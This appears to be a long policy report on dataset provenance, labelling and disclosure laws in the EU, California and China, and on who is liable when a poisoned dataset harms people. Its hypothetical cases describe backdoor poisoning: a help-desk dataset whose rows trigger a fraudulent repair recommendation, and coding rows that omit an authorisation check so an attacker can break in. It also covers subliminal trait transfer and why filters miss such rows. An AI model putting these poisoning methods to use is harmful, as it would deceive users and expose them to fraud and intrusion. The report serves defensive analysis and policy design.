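A newer audit suggests that licence records are still poor. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences require people who redistribute the work to include the licence text, but 96.5% of the datasets didn't have it. A missing licence text doesn't prove that the label is wrong, so this is a different failure from the one in the 2023 audit. Incomplete licences are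 much less common in software. Jewitt and colleagues cite earlier research that found them in 7.3% of npm packages and 13.4% of PyPI packages.

Their study also found that even when a dataset had complete licence notices, only 28% of the models trained on it kept them. A file listing a dataset's known training effects could easily get lost in the same way, unless the training software copies it automatically.

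### Parents that nobody mentions

Few fine-tuning datasets are entirely new. *Tracing the Roots* used AI agents to search the cards, papers and blog posts of 83 popular datasets for their sources, and then to look up the sources of those sources. People reviewed the uncertain links. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them, and nobody had recorded most of these links in any standard form.

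Some datasets contain material their makers probably never noticed. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, included 38% of the questions from Omni-MATH, a test for AI models. The dataset's makers hadn't added the test themselves, but its questions came in through the parent datasets. Poisoned rows could spread in the same way, and a maker who listed only the direct parents might not know where those rows came from.

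When a hub withdraws a dataset, a good lineage record would let it follow the links automatically and alert the owner of every descendant. Reconstructing the links afterwards is a poor substitute, because the agents could find only sources that somebody had mentioned.

### Why fingerprints matter

Many image datasets, such as LAION-5B, are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can switch the pictures by buying an expired domain that the list points to. This can cost as little as $60 for one well-known dataset, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

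A stored hash of each picture would expose the switch. But every large dataset of the previous decade lacked hashes, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and three more were released without them after the paper appeared. Dataset makers had a reason to leave hashes out, since enforcing them cut CC-3M, a set of captioned images, to a third of its size. This is presumably because the check also rejects pictures that websites have harmlessly resized. After the researchers warned them, the makers of LAION-400M added hashes but let users decide whether to check them.

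A hub that stores the data itself mostly avoids that trade-off, because its copy changes only when someone uploads a new version. MLCommons strongly recommends hashes for datasets with fixed versions but advises against them for files that are still changing. The appliance firm could still use hashes by publishing each month's help-desk conversations as a separate file and adding a hash once the month is finished.

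Hashes can't help if an attacker changes the data before it is hashed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its content on a known schedule, so someone could make malicious edits just before the next copy, and the hash of the resulting file would still be valid. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

Trainers can also use hashes to record exactly which files they trained on, as *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed. These records don't show whether the files have been manipulated. But if a hub later publishes a security advisory with the hash of a bad file, trainers can check in seconds whether they used that file.

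### What official guidance asks of suppliers

The NSA and its partners want the people who compile datasets to:

- attach a hash to all the raw data and check periodically that linked data hasn't changed
- sign the original version, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new one
- keep a signed log of changes that allows additions but no deletions or edits
- keep the dataset's description complete, accurate and safe from tampering
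- certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate at publication

Most of this is sensible, and a hub could automate much of it for its uploaders. The certificate is the weak point, since an appliance firm can honestly say that it knows of nothing malicious in its data but can't know what the data will do to every model. The agencies also suggest that users ask suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no *known* compromised data. This is a much better request, because a supplier can meet it by checking each parent dataset against published advisories.

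The US standards agency, NIST, is working on a more detailed template. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, published a draft in July. NIST plans to submit the finished version to INCITS/AI, a US committee that could then propose it as an international standard. Its use would be voluntary. The draft's default version for datasets includes several fields that bear on hidden effects:

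| Field | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| What the dataset contains and how its maker built it | Required |
| How a model generated any synthetic data, and what share of the dataset it makes up | Recommended if there is any |
| Cleaning and filtering | Recommended if the maker did any |
| Limitations that users might not notice | Recommended if the maker knows of any |
| Analysis of risks and impacts | Required if someone has publicly traced harm to this dataset or a similar one |
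| Signed list of hashes | Optional |

The rule on risk analysis is particularly useful because it doesn't require uploaders to predict hidden effects, but once someone has publicly traced harm to a dataset, a label that omits it no longer meets the standard. People will argue about what counts as "similar", though. After Ye and colleagues' experiments, one could say that any cheerful recipe collection is similar to a dataset that made a model more tolerant of drink-driving.

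The field for synthetic data is too loose for this purpose because it covers the "algorithms and software" that generated the rows but doesn't specifically include the teacher's starting model or its instructions. A hub could fix this without waiting for NIST, because the draft lets anyone write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular kind of data. A profile for model-generated data could require both details and the signed hashes.

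### An example label

Suppose the appliance firm has too few real conversations and gets an AI model to write its 5,000 help-desk answers. A good label might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Value against hidden effects | Can the hub check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher model and version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further trained on the firm's 2025 chats | High | Sometimes |
| Instructions to the teacher | "Answer in two sentences. Suggest our own repair service first." | High | Sometimes |
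| Filters | Removed 1,180 answers, including all that admitted not knowing | Medium | Only if the firm supplies the removed rows |
| Parent datasets | Kitchen forum questions, version 3 | Medium | Partly, by comparing rows |
| Known training effects | One test model also recommended the firm for car repairs | High | Yes, by repeating the training |
| Hash | One code for each file | Low, but reveals later changes | Yes |
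| Signer | The firm's company account | Low, but shows who is responsible | Yes |

The teacher's name matters because subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting weights. A software company that planned to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on these answers could use a Llama model instead, or test the finished Qwen model more carefully. The label should name the exact starting model as well as the product, since models with different product names can share a starting model. Outsiders learned that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had the same starting point only because an OpenAI developer said so.

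A hub could make this check automatic. Model pages on Hugging Face already have a field for the model's parent, which Jewitt and colleagues used to trace which models were built from which. If uploaders named the teacher in the same way, the download software could warn a trainer whose chosen model shares an ancestor with the teacher. Uploaders should pick the name from a list instead of typing it. Jewitt and colleagues could not match almost a fifth of the dataset names on model pages to real datasets, and the names were often incomplete.

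Choosing an unrelated student model doesn't prevent every kind of transfer. Ye and colleagues' datasets usually affected models from other families too, because the cause seemed to be in the data itself. These answers openly recommend the firm's repair service, so any student trained on them might learn to push it too.

The teacher's instructions may be even more valuable to record than its name. Nobody could tell from Cloud and colleagues' number lists that the teacher had been told to love owls, but a label quoting its instructions would have revealed it. An honest label would also help with screening, because it would give the teacher's instructions and identify the right model to score the data with, and Cho and colleagues' test for hidden prejudice needs both.

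Subliminal traits survived strict filtering in several experiments, so a long list of removed material under "Filters" does not show that a dataset is safe. The entry is more useful for showing what is missing. Here, a trainer can see that the firm removed every answer that admitted ignorance, and might guess that a model trained on the rest will invent warranty terms.

Some of these details could embarrass the firm or reveal business secrets, and Amironesei and Dunietz accept that makers have to balance openness against confidentiality. A firm that won't publish its full instructions could at least disclose any that favour a product, person or opinion.

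### Uploaders who lie

A malicious uploader will lie on the label, so a hub should never mix the uploader's claims with facts it has checked. The dataset's page could have one box for the uploader's statements, such as the teacher, instructions and filters, and another for what the hub can confirm, such as the hashes, upload date, signature and any rows that match other datasets on the site.

A few claims could move from the first box to the second. If the firm generated its answers on the hub's own servers, the hub could confirm which model and instructions produced them. If the teacher is an openly available model, the hub could run it again with the stated instructions and settings and compare a sample of the answers, although small differences between machines can change the output. Even with these checks, an attacker could use a harmless teacher and keep only the answers that served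 the attack.

Signing the label makes the uploader's statements harder to disown, though it doesn't make them true. If an investigation shows that the named teacher couldn't have written the rows, the hub has evidence of deception, which its rule against misleading content already covers. It wouldn't need to prove what the uploader meant the data to do.

False labels are also less of a concern when nobody is attacking. The appliance firm has little reason to hide that it removed uncertain answers, and it may not realise that trainers would want to know. Labels can prevent many accidents of this kind even if they never stop an attacker.

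Some otherwise honest uploaders have a reason to hide the teacher. In 2023, OpenAI's terms barred people from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues found that those terms applied to 12.3% of the licences they recorded. An uploader who ignored such terms is unlikely to want to name the model on a public page. A hub should therefore accept "model-generated, teacher withheld" as an answer. This is less helpful than a name but much better than a false name, because a trainer will know to test for inherited traits.

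If the uploader leaves the field blank, the page and the download software should both show the teacher as "unknown". Otherwise trainers may assume that people wrote the data.

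## Disclosure laws for training data

The European Union, California and China each require some record of training data. Their rules apply mainly to the companies that build AI products, and none requires a dataset hub or a volunteer uploader to disclose anything about a dataset. The rules also wouldn't reliably let anyone trace a chatbot's misbehaviour to the small dataset that caused it. China's standards come closest, because they call for a record of every outside dataset's name, but the public can't see that record.

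| Rules | Who owes the duty | How much detail | Do they reach a hub or uploader? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Makers of general-purpose AI models | Names of the larger public datasets, descriptions of the rest | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU high-risk rules | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Detailed records for the authorities | Some suppliers, but not those who share open-source components for free | Generally the same maximum |
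| California's AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a public generative AI system | A public summary covering 12 topics | No | None in the law itself |
| China's measures and standards | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Dataset names and sources, in private records | No | Warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service |

A hub that releases its own AI models would owe these duties for them, like any other developer.

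### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but makers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

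The maker must name and link to every "large" public dataset it used, including those on hubs. A dataset is large if it supplies more than 3% of all the data of one type, such as text or images, that the maker took from public datasets. A maker therefore never has to name more than 33 public datasets for text. For smaller public datasets, a general description of the content is enough.

That threshold is far too high to catch poisoned data. If a maker took 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) from public datasets, it wouldn't have to name one that supplied 200 billion. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

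The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright owners and others with legal rights in the data, though it also mentions researchers who study the harms data can cause. Makers must describe how they removed illegal content, but the form has no question about poisoning.

Two of its fields could still help with subliminal learning. A maker must name any general-purpose model it modified to produce the new one and any it used to generate training data. An outsider could use these names to check whether the teacher and student models share a starting point. But this doesn't work for model-generated data from a hub, because the maker reports that data with its other public datasets and doesn't have to say which model generated it.

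Most people who fine-tune a model do not have to publish a summary. A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish one only if the change is big enough to make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model, and the summary then covers only the data it added. The Commission's guidelines put the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For example, fine-tuning with three passes over 5,000 help-desk answers of 100 tokens each uses 1.5 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning takes less than a millionth of the original computing power.

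### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter data rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text. Under Article 10, the maker of such a system must have suitable practices for handling its data, covering where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled it, and what is missing. The help-desk dataset has such a gap, because nobody in it ever admits to not knowing something, but a chatbot for kitchen appliances would not normally count as high-risk.

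Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning and requires makers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks on their training data. Hidden effects that arise by accident aren't attacks, so they fall under Article 10 and the general duty to test the system.

Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. Under Article 8, makers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a maker would probably not break the rules by missing an effect that no available method could find. This standard is low for now because current screening methods are so unreliable, but it should rise as they improve.

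The technical documentation that makers must keep is more useful than the public summary for tracing a fault. It includes information about the origin of the training data, and makers must show it to the authorities on request. They must keep it for ten years, which is long enough for most hidden effects to be discovered. A maker that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the companies that deploy it.

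These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

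### The exception for open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) of the AI Act comes closest to covering uploaders. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. However, it exempts suppliers who offer these to the public under a free and open-source licence, except suppliers of general-purpose models.

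The article doesn't mention datasets, but Recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts data among open-source AI components. The exemption therefore probably covers a volunteer who shares a dataset on Hugging Face under an open licence. A company that sells a dataset to the maker of a hiring system probably has to sign an agreement. Recital 89 encourages but doesn't require people who share free components to document them with model cards and data sheets.

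The exemption depends on the licence, but Mahari and colleagues found that many datasets on Hugging Face don't show one. As written, the law could place more obligations on an uploader who forgot to add a licence than on one who remembered. This seems hard to apply in practice, because the uploader may never learn that a company has used the data. A company that makes high-risk systems would be wiser to avoid unlicensed datasets.

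### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to many of the small developers that the EU's public summary requirement does not cover. *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) became law in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of their training data on their own website before they offer a generative AI system to Californians.

The law covers people and companies that build a generative AI system for public use or substantially modify one, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Small companies, open models and free systems are not exempt, and the duty applies to releases since January 2022. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only for flying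 aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Alston & Bird's *California passes generative AI training transparency bill* says the law could cover products such as support chatbots and shopping assistants.

The summary has to address 12 topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points there are
- what types of data points they are
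- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
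- whether the developer used synthetic data

These topics don't include the data's effect on the model. Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 requires generative AI data disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law also calls only for a "high-level" summary and doesn't define the term. A developer could name a dataset and its uploader, or it could write "public datasets from Hugging Face" and argue that it had given the source. Large companies have chosen to be vague. For example, OpenAI's disclosure groups data from all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI used a particular dataset.

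AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. It isn't clear whether a vague summary would count as a violation, or whether one bad summary would count as one violation or many.

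### xAI's court challenge

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block California's AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and would amount to taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets.

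Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than other speech. California has defended that view on appeal, telling the court that the summaries give consumers facts that help them choose between AI models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies keep too much information about their AI systems to themselves.

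The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. For now, developers still have to comply with AB 2013. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so its ruling won't settle whether the law is constitutional.

The trade-secret argument is weaker for hub datasets than for private ones, because anyone can already download them. The only secret is which ones a company used. xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, and that is a reasonable concern. But a company could keep a complete private record, which would let it trace a fault without revealing its sources to rivals.

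### China's private records

China's rules rely on private records of this kind. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public must use training data from lawful sources and improve its quality. Officials can require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

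Two national standards, both in effect since 1 November 2025, go into much more detail. One is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Under this standard, a company that takes data from an outside organisation or person should record the dataset's name and the organisation it came from, and keep the licence or contract. It should also attach the same source information to each row. The company must separate training data into labelled batches so that it can trace what went into each one.

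If an AI service generated the data, the company has to record the provider, the version and the date it obtained the data. This record would be very useful against subliminal learning, because the AI Act's form doesn't require it for datasets from a hub and AB 2013 doesn't require it at all. But it only works if the uploader named the model on the dataset card, since otherwise the developer can't record it.

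The standard also distinguishes two kinds of data poisoning. In the first, attackers add wrong or irrelevant rows to make a model worse in general. In the second, they add rows with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong answers to particular inputs, as a backdoor does. But the standard only recommends checking for poisoned data, and its assessment method treats that check as optional, so a company can skip it and still pass.

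The other standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Before a company collects data from a source, including an open-source dataset, it must check a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must then repeat the check on the data it has collected and filter all of it before training, for example with keywords or an automated classifier.

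These checks look for bad content in the rows, so they would miss most hidden effects. The recipes that made a model approve of drink-driving would score close to 0%. A help-desk dataset with 50 poisoned rows among 5,000 ordinary ones would pass the source check even if the inspector recognised every poisoned row, because they make up only 1% of the dataset. The filter is supposed to remove those rows before training, but a polite recommendation of a repair service is unlikely to trigger it.

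More usefully, the standard requires companies to inspect their finished models regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find, for instance by further fine-tuning. Inspection can find a backdoor even if nobody spotted the problem in the data, but fine-tuning may not remove it completely.

It is hard to know how closely companies follow these rules. Both documents are recommended standards, but the second supports the government's registration of public AI services, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US research group that translated the second standard, doubts that China can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry. At least one rule looks unworkable. The data standard requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which, taken literally, would limit a company to 100 sources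 of text.

### A bill in the US Congress

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether an AI developer had trained on their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work. The bill would help an author whose stories ended up in a scraped dataset, but not someone who had received dangerous advice from a chatbot and wanted to know which dataset had caused it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

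### Tracing one poisoned dataset

Suppose a software company downloads the help-desk dataset with the 50 poisoned rows, mixes it with a million rows from other public datasets, and fine-tunes an open model on the result to make a chatbot. The company offers the chatbot in Europe, California and China. When a customer types the trigger product code, the chatbot recommends a fraudulent repair service.

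| Where | Must the company disclose or record its data? | Must it name the poisoned dataset? | Who could use the record to trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary chatbot | No, the change to the model is too small | No | Nobody, unless the company kept its own list |
| EU, high-risk system, once the rules apply | Yes, for the authorities | Probably | The company and the authorities |
| California | Yes, if the fine-tuning materially changed the system | Not clearly | Perhaps an outsider, if the summary is unusually detailed |
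| China | Yes, privately | Yes | The company, its assessors and officials |

The customer could not trace the fault on their own under any of these rules. In China, complaining to the company might work, because staff could look up the batch and find the dataset's name. In Europe, the original model's summary would be public, but it wouldn't cover the data this company added. The public record therefore doesn't cover the step at which most small companies use a hub.

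Even if this company owed an EU summary, it probably wouldn't have to name the dataset. If the rows are similar in length, the help-desk data makes up about 0.5% of the mix, well below the 3% threshold. With only 100,000 other rows, it would make up about 5%, and the company would have to name it. It makes little sense for this requirement to depend on how much other data the company used, because the same poisoned rows could be dangerous in either mix.

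A dataset's name alone may not be enough to tell who is affected. If an attacker added the bad rows in the fourth version, people who used the third are safe. The EU's form requires a link, which may lead to the current version instead of the one the developer used. China's standard requires a version number for the AI service that generated any data, but not for a dataset from a hub. AB 2013 requires the dates on which a developer first used its datasets. If the developer also named the dataset, someone could compare these dates with the hub's file history to narrow down the version.

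A law could require anyone who releases a fine-tuned model to keep a private list of every dataset used, however small, with its exact version or file fingerprint. This would supply the missing information, and the training software could write the list automatically. Whoever releases the model could check the list against security advisories, so it would protect people much better than a longer public summary. Keeping the list private would also avoid most of xAI's objection.

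A list of datasets still wouldn't show which one caused a problem that nobody has reported. The company would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time, or search the rows for the product code if it knew that was the trigger.

### Whether hubs should owe these duties too

The main reason to extend disclosure duties to hubs and uploaders is that developers can only disclose what they know. If the dataset card doesn't identify the teacher model or include its instructions, a developer can meet every disclosure duty in Europe, California and China without disclosing the most important risks.

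Gorwa and Veale's argument for treating hosts as points of control applies here too. A hub could require the same few details from every uploader, so that each developer wouldn't have to ask for them separately. The AI Act already has a similar duty for finished products. Under Article 24, a distributor of a high-risk system must check that the right marks and documents are there, but doesn't have to test the system. It must also stop supplying the system if it has reason to think it breaks the rules, and inform the maker or authorities if the system is dangerous.

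Open-source organisations have argued against such duties. In 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION and three other groups asked EU lawmakers to clarify that sharing AI components in a public repository would not make people subject to the AI Act's requirements. These groups had an obvious interest in the outcome, but volunteers might well stop sharing useful data if they risked a fine for filling in a form badly.

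Mullin (2025) makes a related argument about AB 412, a different California bill on AI transparency, in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he says the bill threatened small developers and welcomes the decision to delay it. This concern applies even more strongly to uploaders, many of whom are students or hobbyists with no legal department.

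A duty on uploaders might also be harder to defend in an American court. Judge Bernal accepted AB 2013 at this early stage partly because he saw the summaries as commercial speech. A student who shares a dataset for free isn't selling anything, so a court might apply a stricter test.

These are good reasons not to fine volunteers, but they are much weaker objections to a light duty on large hubs. A hub could meet a duty modelled on Article 24 by requiring uploaders to say how the data was made, accepting "unknown" as an answer, and acting on good evidence of harm. Volunteers would spend a minute answering, and the hub wouldn't have to promise that any dataset was safe. A law could also treat people who sell datasets more strictly than people who give them away, as Article 25(4) already does for suppliers of high-risk systems.

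## Liability for a poisoned dataset

Tracing a fault to a dataset doesn't determine who should pay for the damage. In Europe, the company that trained the model is most likely to pay. A hosting platform is at risk mainly in Europe, and mainly if it ignores a credible report that a dataset is poisoned. No court is known to have ruled on harm from a poisoned training dataset, so lawyers would have to argue from rules written for web pages, books and defective products such as exploding batteries.

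### A florist, a start-up and a backdoor

Suppose someone posts 20,000 programming questions and answers on a dataset hub, for free and under an open licence. In 250 of the rows, the question mentions a particular payment tool, and the code in the answer leaves out the check that a visitor is the shop's administrator. The dataset card describes the rows as ordinary coding help. A start-up fine-tunes an open model on them and, in February 2027, begins selling a coding assistant. Customers install a program that sends their requests to the model on the start-up's servers.

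A self-employed florist in France uses the assistant to build an online shop with that payment tool. She runs the shop on her home computer. The uploader searches the web for shops with the flaw, breaks into hers, copies 3,000 shoppers' addresses and wipes the disk. She loses €40,000 in orders, the shop's database and her family photographs. Recovering the photographs costs €1,500.

In one version of the case, nobody has told the hub about a problem. In the other, a security researcher sent the hub a report two weeks before the start-up downloaded the data, and the hub did nothing. The report identified the dataset version, the 250 rows and the trigger, and included the results of a training run.

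| Who might have to pay? | EU, no report | EU, report ignored | US, no report | US, report ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Yes, if anyone can find them | Yes, if anyone can find them | Yes, if anyone can find them | Yes, if anyone can find them |
| Start-up | Probably, for the photographs | Probably, for the photographs | Possibly | Possibly |
| Hub | No | Possibly, under national law | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

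### Whether the dataset is illegal content

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts a host from liability for what its users upload if the host doesn't know about illegal content or activity, or if it acts quickly once it does. The Act defines illegal content as information that, "in itself or in relation to an activity", breaks EU law or a member state's law.

The florist's lawyers probably could not show that the rows are illegal in themselves. The rows contain bad code, but so does every programming forum. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to distribute a computer program designed mainly for breaking into computers, if the distributor intends that use, but a collection of questions and answers is not obviously a program.

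A better argument is that the uploader posted the rows to prepare a series of break-ins, which are crimes across the EU, so the data relates to an illegal activity. The same 250 rows could be lawful in a labelled research dataset. Similarly, under the Act's preamble, an eyewitness video isn't illegal merely because it shows a crime. A hub would therefore need some evidence of the uploader's purpose, which the false dataset card provides here.

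If the uploader had only been careless, the dataset probably wouldn't be illegal. The hub could still remove it under its own terms, but it would keep the exemption even if it ignored every report. The Act therefore gives hubs little reason to deal with accidental hidden effects.

No court has decided whether a poisoned dataset is illegal content.

### What a report changes in Europe

The hub isn't liable for a poisoned dataset that no one has reported. EU countries can't require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host doesn't lose its exemption from liability because it knows in general that some uploads are illegal. Running a search engine or recommending uploads to users doesn't count as knowing that a particular upload is illegal.

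A report counts as knowledge if it would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The researcher's report probably meets that test, because staff could open the 250 rows, see the same missing check in each and compare them with the dataset card. An emailed complaint that "this dataset makes models act strangely" would not be enough.

A report is hard to assess when the alleged trait leaves no visible trace in the dataset's rows, because the hub would have to train a model to confirm it. The Act doesn't specify how much technical testing a diligent host must do, or how many hours or days it has to act "expeditiously". Courts have yet to settle either point for datasets.

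Even if the hub lost the exemption, the florist would still need a claim under national law, because the Act only determines when a host can't be liable. In France she would have to show that the hub was at fault and that its inaction caused her loss. She has a fair argument on causation, since the start-up downloaded the data two weeks after the report.

If the start-up had downloaded the dataset the day before the report, removal would have come too late, and only a warning could have helped her. But the exemption requires a host only to remove the content or disable access to it. The Act's biggest gap for datasets is that a hub could do this without telling anyone who already had the data, and still be protected.

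Hubs don't lose the exemption just by screening uploads voluntarily, but what they find can count as knowledge. An unconfirmed alarm shouldn't count, because many would be false. It probably would count as knowledge if a hub trained a model on the dataset as a test and the model reliably wrote the flaw into its code.

The exemption also depends on the host staying fairly neutral. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces this rule to two cases in the EU's highest court, Google France v. Louis Vuitton and L'Oréal v. eBay, which distinguish a "neutral role" from an "active role". A hub that put the coding dataset in a staff-picked collection would be in a weaker position than one that only stored it. Its position would be weaker still if it had trained the assistant. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face has sold a service that trains and deploys a model from an uploaded dataset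 without the customer writing any code.

Some lawyers think the exemption is already too generous. Van de Kerkhof points out in *To Host or Not to Host* that hosts now have sophisticated moderation systems, yet their exemption seems to be widening. The court did limit the exemption in December 2025, when it held in the Russmedia case that an online marketplace couldn't use it to avoid its duties under data protection law, and had to check adverts for sensitive personal data before publishing them. That ruling doesn't cover a coding dataset without personal data.

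### Appeals and small hubs

If the hub removes the dataset or ranks it lower in search results, it has to explain why to the uploader. The explanation must include the facts the hub relied on, the law or term of service it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The uploader then has at least six months to complain for free, and the hub can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. The researcher could use the same process if the hub rejected the report.

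Either of them could also go to an independent dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases. Its decisions aren't binding, but if the uploader wins, the hub must pay the body's fees and the uploader's other reasonable expenses. These could well include the cost of training models to show that the data is harmless.

Hubs run by firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets don't have to run a complaints system or deal with the dispute bodies. They still have to accept reports and give reasons. That seems about right, since a small hub's reporting form may be the only protection its users have.

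The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale note that hubs tend to fall below such thresholds because they affect the public indirectly, through a much smaller number of developers. A poisoned dataset could affect millions of people through a popular chatbot without any of them counting as the hub's users.

### What the florist could claim from the start-up

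The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is the florist's best route to compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it applies to products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). If the start-up had launched its assistant earlier, the 1985 rules would apply, unless it later changed the product substantially.

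The start-up couldn't avoid liability by blaming the hacker, because a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. It couldn't exclude liability by contract either, and a warning to "check all code before use" doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The florist would normally have to prove the defect and its link to her loss. A court can order the start-up to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its list of training datasets. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

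The start-up could argue that the assistant worked properly and that the code it wrote caused the harm. The preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. But she is suing over the assistant, and the preamble also holds manufacturers responsible for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument looks stronger, though no court has decided the point.

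A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The start-up's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence would probably fail even without a report, because a security expert who read the right rows would have seen the missing check. The defence would be much stronger for a trait passed on by subliminal learning.

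A public report would make the defence nearly hopeless, even if the report appeared after the launch, because the relevant period lasts as long as the start-up can update the assistant. It is less clear whether a private report in the hub's inbox counts as accessible knowledge. Individual countries can abolish this defence for some kinds of product.

Even if the florist wins, she won't recover much:

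| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| €1,500 to recover the family photographs | Yes |
| The shop's database | No, because she used it for work |
| €40,000 in lost orders | No, because they follow from the loss of business data |
| The shoppers' leaked addresses | No, though data protection law may give the shoppers a claim |

She would get €1,500 of her €41,500. A florist trading through a company would get nothing for the company's losses, because only natural persons can claim. For her other €40,000, she would have to rely on her contract with the start-up or on national rules about fault. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal to make fault-based claims over AI easier.

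### Whether a free dataset is a product

A dataset probably isn't a product under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, because the preamble excludes information and the content of digital files. It could still be a "component", which the directive defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product. No court has decided whether training data is "integrated into" a model, and the point is debatable because the data shapes the model's weights but isn't stored in them in any ordinary sense.

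The directive would not cover the uploader in this case, because it applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The uploader would still be liable under ordinary national law. The directive could cover a company that gave away a dataset to promote a paid service, since a free product can still be a commercial one.

The hub is almost certainly outside the directive too, because a start-up that downloads a free dataset isn't buying anything. An online platform can be liable like a shop only if it lets consumers buy from traders, makes the product look like its own, and fails to name a responsible supplier within a month of the victim's request.

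### The Cyber Resilience Act

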